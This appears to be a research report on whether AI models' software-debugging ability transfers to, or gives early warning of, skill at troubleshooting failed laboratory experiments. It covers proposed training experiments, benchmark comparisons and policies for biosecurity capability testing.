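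Test conditions can also differ between related models. OpenAI ran ProtocolQA without web browsing for its Codex models so that they couldn't find the answers online. If the general models had web access, that difference would explain some of any gap in scores.

Outside evaluators could avoid many of these problems by running their own comparison. They would test a coding model and a related general-purpose model on locating faults in programs and in routine protocols. Both models would be tested in the same week, with the same reasoning effort and no web access. The evaluators would publish the result for every question, with refusals listed separately. If exactly one of the two models was right on 20% of the questions, detecting a true difference of 5 percentage points in accuracy would take about 630 questions per field. Expert-written protocol questions are too expensive to produce in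 that quantity for one pair of models, but evaluators could reuse the same set for every later pair.

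## Training in one domain and testing in another

Related models are hard to compare mainly because only the developer knows what the extra training contained. An evaluator can avoid this problem by doing the training herself. She trains a copy of a general model only on debugging software, then tests whether the copy has become better at explaining why PCRs and esterifications failed.

In several experiments, researchers have trained models on mathematics, code or planning puzzles and tested them on other subjects. None of these experiments used debugging for training and laboratory failures for testing.

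### How to test transfer directly

Comparing scores before and after training isn't enough to show that troubleshooting skill has transferred. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which models got better at reasoning tasks even when the rewards were random or wrong, an effect that was strongest in the Qwen models. Practice at debugging might therefore also raise a score without teaching the model anything about finding faults.

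The evaluator therefore needs several copies of the same model, trained equally long on different material.

| Copy | Extra training | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Name the faulty line in a program and explain how it caused the wrong output | Whether practice at finding faults helps elsewhere |
| Programming | Write programs from descriptions | How much comes from code in general |
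| Reading | Name the one line in a document that answers a question | How much comes from careful reading and giving a single answer |
| Protocols | Name the faulty step in a routine protocol | Whether the protocol test can detect an improvement |
| Untrained | None | The starting point |

The four trained copies should get the same number of examples, of similar length, with the same training settings. Let D be a copy's score on new debugging questions and P its score on protocol questions. The share of the debugging gain that carries over to protocols is:

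transfer = (P_debugging − P_control) / (D_debugging − D_control)

Suppose the untrained copy scores 50% on both tests, the programming copy scores 60% on debugging and 55% on protocols, and the debugging copy scores 80% on debugging and 58% on protocols. Compared with the untrained copy, the debugging copy gains 30 points on debugging and 8 on protocols, so transfer is 8/30, or 27%. Five of those 8 points came from practice with code in general, so using the programming copy as the control lowers transfer to 3/20, or 15%.

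The evaluator would repeat the calculation with the reading copy as the control, and again for failed syntheses. If even the protocols copy doesn't improve on the protocol questions, either its training didn't work or the test can't detect improvement, so a lack of improvement in the debugging copy would be weak evidence against transfer.

### Children who learned to debug

Psychologists ran a similar experiment on children in the 1980s, when many schools taught Logo, a simple programming language. Teachers hoped it would improve their pupils' thinking in general. Daily Papert's *Debate Grows on LOGO's Effect on Thinking Skills* reproduces a press report about studies at the Bank Street College of Education in New York. The studies found no exceptional problem-solving skills that the children could transfer to other settings. Roy Pea, who conducted them, recommended that teachers explicitly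 show pupils how to apply the principles of programming elsewhere.

In 1988 the psychologists David Klahr and Sharon Carver reported a more encouraging result. Children in ordinary Logo courses had not discovered effective debugging methods on their own, so Klahr and Carver directly taught debugging steps, such as describing how the result differs from the goal and working out which part of the program could cause that difference. After the lessons, the children were better at finding and correcting errors in written instructions that had nothing to do with programming.

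This is good evidence that a method of troubleshooting can transfer, but the conditions were favourable because the task used everyday instructions, which anyone can follow. Diagnosing a failed PCR would have required knowledge the children didn't have.

The contrast between the two results also matters for training a model, because rewarding it only when its repaired program passes the tests is like leaving children to discover debugging for themselves. When Zhan and colleagues trained a model this way, it repaired more programs but made more unnecessary edits. The evaluator could train a second debugging copy with the same kind of reward, to test whether transfer depends on asking the model to identify the fault.

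### Training models to find mistakes

The earliest of the language model experiments tested whether models could learn to find mistakes in general. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best model tested, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none only 53% of the time.

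Models corrected mistakes more easily than they found them. When Tyen and colleagues told a model where its first mistake was and let it continue from there, it reached the right answer on 18% to 44% of the problems it had got wrong, depending on the puzzle. When they gave it a random location instead, it solved only 5% to 22% of them. *RepoDebug* suggests the same about software, where models that found the faulty line usually repaired it.

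Tyen and colleagues then trained a small model to find mistakes in four kinds of puzzle and tested it on the fifth. They compared it with a much larger model that had seen only three examples. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, shows what a model would score by always answering "no mistake".

| Puzzle left out of the training | Small trained model | Larger model with three examples | Always "no mistake" |
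|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 22.3% | 11.7% | 11.3% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 37.7% | 18.0% | 13.3% |
| Logical deduction | 6.0% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Arithmetic | 26.0% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Matching brackets | 33.6% | 11.0% | 7.9% |

The small model scored higher than the larger one on four of the five puzzles, but the larger one did hardly better than answering "no mistake" every time. The bracket comparison may also be unfair. The bracket score of 33.57% doesn't match any whole number of solutions out of the 592 used for the larger model, but it does match 331 out of the full set of 986. Always answering "no mistake" on that full set would score 34%. The evidence of transfer is therefore clearest for sorting words and tracking objects. Tyen and colleagues don't report how the small model did before its training, so we can't tell how much the training added.

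*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first mistake in students' mathematics, even when given a correct solution for comparison. Newer models are much better. On 100 artificial reasoning problems in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), GPT-4o found the first unsupported step 16% of the time and Gemini 3.1 found it 82.5% of the time.

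Most of the later experiments train a process reward model, which scores each step of a written solution. They usually measure it with an F1 score that penalises false alarms. If a is the accuracy on solutions that contain a mistake and b is the accuracy on correct ones, then:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A model that always answers "no mistake" gets an F1 of zero. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* describes training a model to find mistakes in artificial logic problems and testing it on mathematics. Its F1 rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. The larger gain with more examples suggests that the training caused the improvement, but the paper doesn't include a comparison with a model trained on 20,000 examples of something else.

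### From planning puzzles to biology and chemistry

Practice at finding errors has also improved scores in biology and chemistry. For *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) generated about a million steps from planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks in a given order. A program scored each step from 0, for a move that breaks the rules, to 1, for a move on the shortest route to the goal.

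Pisano and Navigli trained some models on marked mathematics solutions alone and others on the same solutions plus the planning data. They tested the models partly on MR-Ben, where a model has to find the first mistake in step-by-step answers to questions in several subjects. The table gives F1 scores for two of the starting models.

| Test | Qwen, mathematics only | Qwen, with planning | Llama, mathematics only | Llama, with planning |
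|---|---|---|---|---|
| New planning puzzles | 54.6 | 90.8 | 50.2 | 94.5 |
| A type of planning puzzle not used in training | 25.7 | 80.7 | 63.7 | 79.1 |
| Biology | 21.9 | 27.1 | 25.0 | 36.6 |
| Chemistry | 29.7 | 37.6 | 27.3 | 36.4 |
| Medicine | 23.9 | 30.0 | 24.0 | 35.5 |

The planning data contain no biology or chemistry, yet both scores rose in both models. The gains were about a seventh to a quarter of the gain on new planning puzzles. From a sample of 100 answers, Pisano and Navigli concluded that the planning data particularly helped models catch wrong assumptions and badly framed problems. They suggest that checking whether each move is allowed teaches a habit of checking preconditions. The same habit could help with a protocol, where a step often depends on an earlier one.

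But the models trained on planning also had far more training data, and no model was trained on the same amount of extra data from another subject. The results also depend on technical choices. Pisano and Navigli compared two Qwen models trained on essentially the same mathematics data, one to sort steps into categories and the other to predict a score for each step. The second model's average F1 on MR-Ben was 5.1 points higher, nearly as much as the 5.9 points that the planning data added. Some of the gain from planning could therefore come from better-adjusted scores rather than better diagnosis.

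Finding a mistake in a written answer also differs from explaining why an experiment failed, because the cause of a failed PCR, for example, may not appear in the text.

The change of subject only partly explains the low scores. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a process reward model trained and tested on the same 14 subjects had an F1 of only 49.5, even though every step of the training solutions was marked. Training on mathematics alone also has limits, and *VersaPRM* (2025) responds to them by training on examples from many subjects.

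### Where training on mathematics and code helps

More studies have trained models to solve problems than to find mistakes. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a model on mathematics alone. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, trained three copies of one model, one on mathematics, one on code and one on questions that depend on background knowledge. Cheng and colleagues trained a separate copy on each of six subjects, using 3,000 examples per subject from Guru, a collection they built. All three experiments used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers.

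| Study | Starting model | Where gains spread | Where they stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics to graduate science, programming and planning | Medical questions and following instructions, which barely improved |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Mathematics to code; knowledge questions to mathematics | Mathematics or code to knowledge questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance |
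| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5, with 7 and 32 billion parameters | Other subjects to mathematics, code and science | Logic puzzles, predicting what a program does, and reading tables |

Huan and colleagues report the largest gains. After training on mathematics, their model's score rose from 42.6% to 57.7% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate science test, and from 29.7% to 40.6% on LiveCodeBench. On HeadQA, a test of medical questions, it rose only from 37.6% to 40.2%.

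The paper reports a transfer figure of 79.6%, which is the average relative gain on other reasoning tests divided by the average relative gain on mathematics. Most of that figure comes from a single planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that test, recalculating from the printed scores gives about 15%. The low starting score may mean that the model often failed to answer in the required format, in which case almost any training could have produced much of the gain.

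The type of training also mattered. Huan and colleagues trained another copy to imitate a larger model's solutions to the same mathematics problems. It did nearly as well on mathematics and graduate science, but its LiveCodeBench score fell to 21.9% and its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. If an evaluator trained a model to imitate debugging solutions, similar damage to its other abilities might keep its protocol score from rising and hide any transfer, so reinforcement learning would be a better choice.

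Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee transfer, though. Hu and colleagues trained each copy of the model on 40,000 problems with the same algorithm and settings, so the copies serve as controls for one another. The copy trained on mathematics and the copy trained on code both got significantly worse at the knowledge questions. The copy trained on knowledge questions improved at mathematics but got worse at knowledge questions, possibly because those questions have so little in common with one another.

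This is the closest of the three to the ideal design, and its result appears to count against transfer from debugging to biology. But the model has only 1.5 billion parameters and probably knows little medicine or law, which limits how far better reasoning could have raised its scores. Before this training, it had also learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The models that Huan et al. and Cheng et al. started from had not, so they may have had more to gain from any practice at reasoning.

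Cheng and colleagues attribute their results to the models' earlier training. In their view, that training included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so practice in any subject helps a model use what it has already learned. It included fewer logic puzzles of the type used in the experiment, so a model has to learn those directly. Hu and colleagues instead emphasise the form of the reasoning. Mathematics and code proceed by exact steps, while medical and legal questions require judgement about incomplete information.

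If Cheng and colleagues are right, debugging practice should help with diagnosing a failed PCR, because PCR is a standard technique that many textbooks and manuals describe. It should help little if Hu and colleagues are right, because the diagnosis depends on background knowledge and incomplete evidence. Under either explanation, little should transfer to an obscure synthesis, so only routine failures would distinguish between the two.

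Transfer can be limited even within software. Cheng and colleagues found that training on other subjects, including writing code, did little to help models predict the output of a short program without running it. Debugging by reading requires this kind of prediction, so practice at writing code may not improve a model's ability to find faults. This is a good reason to include the programming copy in the experiment.

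The difficulty of the training problems also affects transfer. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a mixed set of mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, the test of short programs, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Similarly, an evaluator who trained a model on only the hardest bugs might get the best debugging score but the least transfer.

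### Learning from corrections

Troubleshooters also have to change their minds when a check contradicts them. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, trained the model Gemma-3-12B-IT in a similar skill, revising its answers in response to feedback. The model acted as a student and had up to four turns to solve a mathematics problem. A second model acted as a teacher, which knew the correct answer and commented on each attempt. The student received a reward only if it reached a correct solution.

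Cook and colleagues also tested the student on programming problems, with a teacher that could see the results of running the code. The student's first attempts were about as good as the untrained model's, but it gained noticeably more from the teacher's comments over the following turns. Training on code and testing on mathematics also worked. Cook and colleagues report the size of these gains only in graphs.

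This experiment has a better control than most, another copy of the model that practised on the same mathematics problems with the same algorithm but without a teacher. Its first attempts at the programming problems were also about as good as the untrained model's, but it gained less from the comments. The difference must therefore come from practice at using corrections rather than from extra mathematics.

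The result supports the idea that one part of troubleshooting, responding to evidence, can transfer between subjects. A PCR student who keeps blaming her template after the control fails lacks this skill. But the teacher in the experiment knows the answer, or at least the test results, and can point out what is wrong, whereas a student with a blank gel has to work out what it means without that help. The experiment also tested transfer between mathematics and code, the pair of subjects where Hu and colleagues found that gains spread most easily.

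Cook and colleagues also found that the model was slow to learn on its own that asking questions was useful. When they first trained it on conversations that included good questions, it asked more questions and solved more problems. On problems where the teacher revealed the information a little at a time, it was more than five times as likely to ask for clarification as the original model. Direct teaching also worked better than discovery for the children Klahr and Carver studied.

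### What the full experiment would require

Training the copies would take fairly little data and computing power. Cook and colleagues used 2,000 problems, and Hu and colleagues trained their small models on eight graphics processors. An evaluator can generate thousands of program bugs automatically, as PDB's developers did.

Getting enough test questions is the hard part. In the example above, the debugging copy beat the programming copy by 3 percentage points on protocols. If exactly one of the two copies is right on 20% of the questions, the evaluator needs about 1,700 questions for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. LabCompiler's set of 2,000 altered protocols is large enough, although it omits the failed results. For syntheses, the evaluator would have to build a set from high-throughput experiments.

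She should also train each copy several times, because two runs with the same data can end with different scores. If the protocol score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 2.8 points, almost as large as the effect. With five runs of each copy, the standard error would fall to about 1.3 points.

Testing one starting model isn't enough either, because training in one domain can raise one model's scores elsewhere and lower another's. Hu and colleagues compared 18 released models with the versions that preceded their reinforcement learning. Two were coding models from the same family. Outside programming, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 23 points, while the 14-billion-parameter model gained 24. When Hu and colleagues trained models on mathematics themselves, scores in other subjects fell by 1.8 points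 for the DeepSeek model but rose by 1.4 for a Llama model.

The evaluator could run a smaller pilot with existing material. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), MR-Ben covers code, biology and chemistry in the same format. The evaluator could train one copy of a model to find mistakes in solutions to programming problems and another to write such solutions, then test both on MR-Ben's biology and chemistry questions. The pilot wouldn't involve any failed experiments. But if practice at finding mistakes in code didn't help with mistakes in written biology, it would be less likely to help with a failed PCR, where much of the evidence isn't written down.

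## Using debugging scores as an early warning

Debugging scores could be a useful warning even if practice at debugging never improves an answer about a failed PCR, just as a falling barometer warns of a storm without causing it. To be useful, the scores must rise before laboratory troubleshooting improves, and do so reliably enough for a developer or a government to act on them.

### What a leading indicator has to do

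A leading indicator is a measure used to predict a later change in something else. It has to change early enough to leave time for a response, such as writing new tests or strengthening a model's safeguards. It must also miss few such changes and raise few false alarms, because people stop responding to an alarm that is usually wrong.

A high correlation between debugging and protocol scores doesn't guarantee that debugging scores will provide an early warning. Suppose each of ten successive models scores 5 points higher than the last on both. The correlation is 1, but the scores rise at the same time, so debugging scores provide no advance warning. If protocol scores ran one release ahead of debugging scores, the correlation would still be 1, but the warning would come one release too late.

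Debugging scores have an advantage over protocol tests as an early warning only where protocol tests are missing or too expensive, for example on dozens of unfinished versions of a model saved during training. Otherwise, an evaluator can run both tests on the same day, and she can get an early warning from the protocol test itself by acting when a model comes within a few points of the expert threshold. She could also get one from debugging scores. If models that score 70% on debugging usually reach the expert threshold on protocols, she could act at 60%, but she would have to assume that scores in the two fields rise together.

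A warning based on debugging scores can also be wrong about many models even when the correlation is high. Imagine 100 models whose TroubleshootingBench scores average 21%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, about ten models exceed the 36.4% expert threshold. Suppose debugging scores also follow a bell curve and correlate with these scores at 0.75, about typical for two benchmarks. Only about five of the ten best debuggers would then exceed the threshold, so a warning that flagged all ten would include about five false alarms and miss about five models that do exceed it.

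Debugging scores don't need to correlate strongly with biological and chemical troubleshooting skill after controlling for general ability in order to forecast it. A correlation that comes from general ability predicts just as well as long as it holds, but it may not hold if developers begin to specialise their models.

### Whether software came first

The best public record of the order of events is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government published on 18 December 2025 (AISI, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). It only covers models released up to October 2025, so it is weaker evidence about current ability.

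| Test | Bar | When models passed it | Latest result in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | Expert score of 38% | Early 2024 | Up to 60% above experts |
| Open-ended chemistry questions | Expert score of 48% | No separate date found | Behind biology but catching up |
| Laboratory troubleshooting, text only | Expert scores of 44% (biology) and 38% (chemistry) | Mid-2024 | Almost 90% above experts |
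| Laboratory troubleshooting with images | Expert scores of 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Mid-2025 | Above experts |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | No expert score | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% success by mid-2025 |

At face value, models' software skills lagged behind their laboratory skills. Models passed the experts at laboratory troubleshooting in mid-2024, but a year later they still failed more than half of the hour-long software tasks. An evaluator who had waited to test laboratory skills until models could complete half of those software tasks would have been at least a year late.

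The bars measure different things, though. A model could outscore the biology experts with 40%. A competent programmer would presumably finish most of the hour-long software tasks, so 40% on those tasks is well below expert level. AISI sorted the software tasks by experts' estimates of how long they would take, and the results don't include human scores.

The tasks also differ in length. Most of the earlier biology tests surveyed in *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in computational biology, are short questions or isolated analyses. Software tests range from SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.6 Sol takes an average of three minutes per task, to SWE-Marathon, whose 20 projects would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. If AISI had asked short questions about program bugs and compared the answers with those of programmers, software might well have come first.

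The date when models passed experts at even a single skill depends on the test. In laboratory troubleshooting, models passed them in mid-2024 on AISI's questions, but only in late 2025 on TroubleshootingBench, with refusals counted as correct. On the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, even GPT-6 Astra scored below the expert baseline, which OpenAI set by giving 108 questions to 19 scientists with PhDs. With this much uncertainty, a lead of a few months in debugging scores would be far too small to detect.

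AISI's charts track the best score so far, whichever model achieved it. The order they show is therefore for the industry as a whole, and one developer's models could follow a different order.

Software scores can also rise without any change in the model. AISI reported that in late 2024 the best scaffolds (outside software that gives a model tools and divides up its work) raised success on SWE-bench by almost 40% over the best model with a basic scaffold. Such a jump would trigger a warning based on debugging scores even though the model's knowledge of PCR had not changed. The leaked fixes that have inflated some SWE-bench scores would do the same.

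A later edition might resolve some of this if it gave a separate date for chemistry. AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions, but a brief search found no second edition.

### Time horizons in different fields

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has a way of putting different fields on one scale. It measures each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. If h is the horizon, t the length of a task and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, the chance of success is:

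p = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks it is about 0.6, so a model with a one-hour horizon should complete about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies this formula to nine existing benchmarks.

| Field | Horizon in the first half of 2025 | Growth |
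|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and programming | 50 to more than 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving cars | Measured by a different method | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful figure, because longer videos were hardly harder | — |

Software skill comes closest to working as a leading indicator in the case of computer use. The two fields improved at similar rates, with computer use about two years behind. But the lead shrinks as progress speeds up. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take about 23 months at one doubling every four months, but only 11 months at one every two months.

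METR suggests that poor tools may have held back AI computer use. The developers of one benchmark attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Nobody could predict from a model's programming scores when someone would fix its clicking. Laboratory troubleshooting could have its own bottleneck, such as a lack of tacit knowledge or difficulty reading a faint gel, and software scores wouldn't help predict when that would be fixed either.

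Science questions, however, had time horizons similar to those for software. If laboratory troubleshooting resembles them, software debugging scores would give no early warning. METR included no laboratory work and lists ProtocolQA only as a possible future experiment. METR's method might not suit ProtocolQA, because it works only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. A protocol question may be hard because the fault is obscure, yet an expert who has seen that fault before could identify it in seconds.

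Newer work from METR mostly adds reasons for caution. A note by one of the main researchers (METR, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper bound is 11 times the lower, a gap of about three and a half doublings. METR's January update of the software series (METR, 2026) found the same long-run doubling time as before, 196 days, so the interval covers nearly two years of progress. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because both attempt the same tasks. METR was also running short of software tasks longer than two hours, and scores can't serve as an early warning once they saturate.

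The note repeats that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR updates its results, still refers readers to the earlier comparison, and no newer figures across fields were found.

### A possible missed warning and a possible false alarm

A recent release suggests how an early warning based on debugging scores could miss an improvement in laboratory performance. After extra biology training, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did better than GPT-5.5 on laboratory work, while OpenAI considered its other abilities comparable. If those abilities include debugging, an evaluator watching only debugging scores would have seen no reason to test the model. Some of the gain may come from fewer refusals, but the same problem would arise with any model that a developer trained further on laboratory work alone.

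GPT-5.5 may be an example of a false alarm, because it improved at simulated network attacks but apparently not much at helping biologists. It completed 14 of 15 attacks, up from 11 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested whether GPT-5.5 could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security. According to OpenAI, CAISI found no sign that it gave broadly more help than a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained not to refuse, even though GPT-5 is several releases older than GPT-5.4 Thinking.

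This evidence is only suggestive, because attacking networks is different from debugging, and helping experts is different from troubleshooting for novices. SecureBio also tested GPT-5.5 and placed it among the best models on its biology questions. A warning based on software performance would therefore have been false by CAISI's measure but arguably right by SecureBio's.

### Biology as a stand-in for chemistry

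OpenAI already uses biological tests to judge chemical threats as well. Its safety framework puts biological and chemical threats in a single category with two levels, High and Critical, and the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card applies this approach to both levels. OpenAI says it does this because biological threats are potentially more severe.

The policy is partly sensible because safeguards apply to the category as a whole. If a model reaches High in biology before chemistry, the chemistry safeguards also start early. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High, and a poor chemistry score wouldn't have changed that. At this level, the most likely mistake is applying safeguards to chemistry before they are needed.

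But severity doesn't make biology scores a good guide to chemistry. A model could reach the Critical level in chemistry first, with no test to show it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card describes four tests for that level, all of which concern proteins, viruses or both, and predicting how a protein behaves has little to do with explaining why a synthesis failed. A developer could cause chemistry to reach Critical first by training a model heavily on chemistry, or by filtering biology out of the training data while leaving chemistry in.

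Which field appears to lead in AISI's results depends on which experts it recruited and how hard its questions were. AISI found models further ahead of experts in biology than in chemistry, which suggests that biology leads and would support OpenAI's choice, but the experts' scores alone could produce that pattern. A model that answered 60% of the questions correctly in both fields would be 58% above the biology experts and only 25% above the chemistry experts, because the chemists scored higher. On the troubleshooting questions, where the chemists scored lower, the same 60% would put the model 36% above the biology experts and 58% above the chemistry experts.

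OpenAI makes the opposite assumption about software. It didn't repeat its AI self-improvement tests for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, saying that the extra biology data was unrelated to that skill. It is plausible that performance in biology helps predict performance in chemistry but not in AI research, though no published correlation was found to support either assumption. AISI could check the assumption about chemistry with data it probably already has, since it has tested more than 30 models and has questions in both sciences.

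### A forecast for TroubleshootingBench

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to rely on debugging scores to predict if a new model will reach the 36.4% expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench. All its earlier models scored below that threshold. The developer fits a line through their debugging and TroubleshootingBench scores, and the line predicts that the new model will score 30% on TroubleshootingBench.

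That prediction is useful only with an estimate of its likely error. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 points, the threshold is (36.4 − 30) / 8 = 0.8 standard deviations above the prediction, and the chance of exceeding it is 21%. If the standard deviation is 4 points, the threshold is 1.6 standard deviations above the prediction, and the chance is about 5%.

The error depends on the correlation. If r is the correlation between the two tests and s is the standard deviation of TroubleshootingBench scores across models, then:

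standard deviation of the error = s × √(1 − r²)

Among the 100 imaginary models, s was 12 points. A correlation of 0.75 therefore gives an error of about 8 points. Halving that error to 4 points would require a correlation of about 0.94, which few pairs of benchmarks come close to.

Whether a 5% chance justifies a direct test depends on the costs. If a test costs C and missing a capable model costs L, the developer should test when the chance exceeds C / L. If a test costs £20,000 and a miss costs £1 million, the break-even chance is 2%, so both forecasts justify testing. With a forecast error of 8 points, the developer would need to test every model with a predicted score above about 20%, but an error of 4 points would raise that threshold to about 28%. A more accurate forecast therefore saves some direct tests but doesn't remove the need for them.

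The calculation also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones. Suppose the developer has given it extra biology training that adds 7.4 points, which was GPT-Rosalind-5.5's lead on OpenAI's laboratory test, without changing its debugging score. The line still predicts 30%, but the best estimate is now 37.4%. The less precise forecast gives a 21% chance of passing the threshold when the true chance is 55%, and the more precise forecast gives 5% when the true chance is 60%. The more precise forecast is further off because it allows for smaller errors in the prediction.

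Before fitting the line, the developer must also decide how to count refusals. For GPT-6 Astra, that choice changes the score by 15 points, much more than either forecasting error.

The forecast comes too late for the leading models, since Astra is already well past the threshold by either count. A harder replacement test would need a new line fitted to new scores, and with only a handful of models, the line's prediction error would be uncertain. By the time a developer has enough scores to estimate the relationship well, new models may already score near the test's maximum.

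### Three ways to use the scores

An evaluator could rely on debugging scores alone, use them to decide which models to test directly, or test every model directly. The table compares these options for the 100 imaginary models, assuming for simplicity that direct tests are always right. Ten of the models pass the threshold, and debugging correlates with laboratory troubleshooting at 0.75. Flagging the 26 best debuggers catches about eight of the ten.

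| Policy | Direct tests | Models wrongly restricted | Capable models missed | Cost when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on debugging | 0 | 18 | 2 | Scientists lose a harmless tool, or a capable model goes out without safeguards |
| Let debugging trigger direct tests | 26 | 0 | 2 | An unnecessary test, or a capable model goes out without safeguards |
| Always test directly | 100 | 0 | 0 | Money and expert time spent on models far below the threshold |

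If a high debugging score triggers further testing, that testing removes the false alarms but none of the misses, because nobody tests the models that score below the threshold. A lower threshold would miss fewer capable models, but to catch about 95% of them it would have to flag roughly 45 of the 100 models. With a correlation of 0.94, flagging about 18 would be enough.

The evaluator could also test a random sample of the models that didn't trigger a warning. Testing 10 of those 74 would have only a 25% chance of finding at least one of the two misses, but samples taken over several years would show whether the link between debugging and protocol scores was weakening. Any model with extra training in biology or chemistry should be tested directly, whatever its debugging score, because the warning is most likely to miss these models.

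OpenAI uses a different kind of trigger for cybersecurity, which it calls canary thresholds. It studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It has a benchmark for each skill. GPT-5.4 Thinking met all three thresholds, so OpenAI treated the model as High capability even though it couldn't be certain the model had reached that level.

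This works because OpenAI considers strong results on all three benchmarks necessary, but not sufficient, for High capability. A low score can therefore rule out High capability, while a high score is a reason for caution. A low debugging score can't rule out skill at diagnosing failed experiments, because nobody has shown that this skill requires being good at debugging. An early-warning test for laboratory troubleshooting would have to measure something the work clearly requires, such as basic knowledge of what each reagent does.

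Testing every model directly also adds little cost once the protocol questions exist, especially when language models mark the answers. The developer has to pay for the questions under the trigger policy too, because it needs them as soon as a debugging score triggers the direct test. Using debugging scores to decide when to test saves a lot of money only when the direct test is a laboratory trial with human participants.

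In a randomised laboratory trial with 153 participants, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that using models did not significantly increase completed work, despite the models' ability on tests. A trial this size could miss a modest benefit, but the result suggests that high scores even on a direct written test can be a false alarm about what people achieve at the bench.

A sensible compromise is to give every new model the written laboratory tests and reserve trials with people for models whose scores on those tests rise sharply. Debugging scores would then be useful mainly during training, when a developer saves a new version every few days and wants to know which to test first. A jump in debugging scores would be a reason to run the protocol questions that week, but the developer would run them before release even if debugging scores stayed flat.
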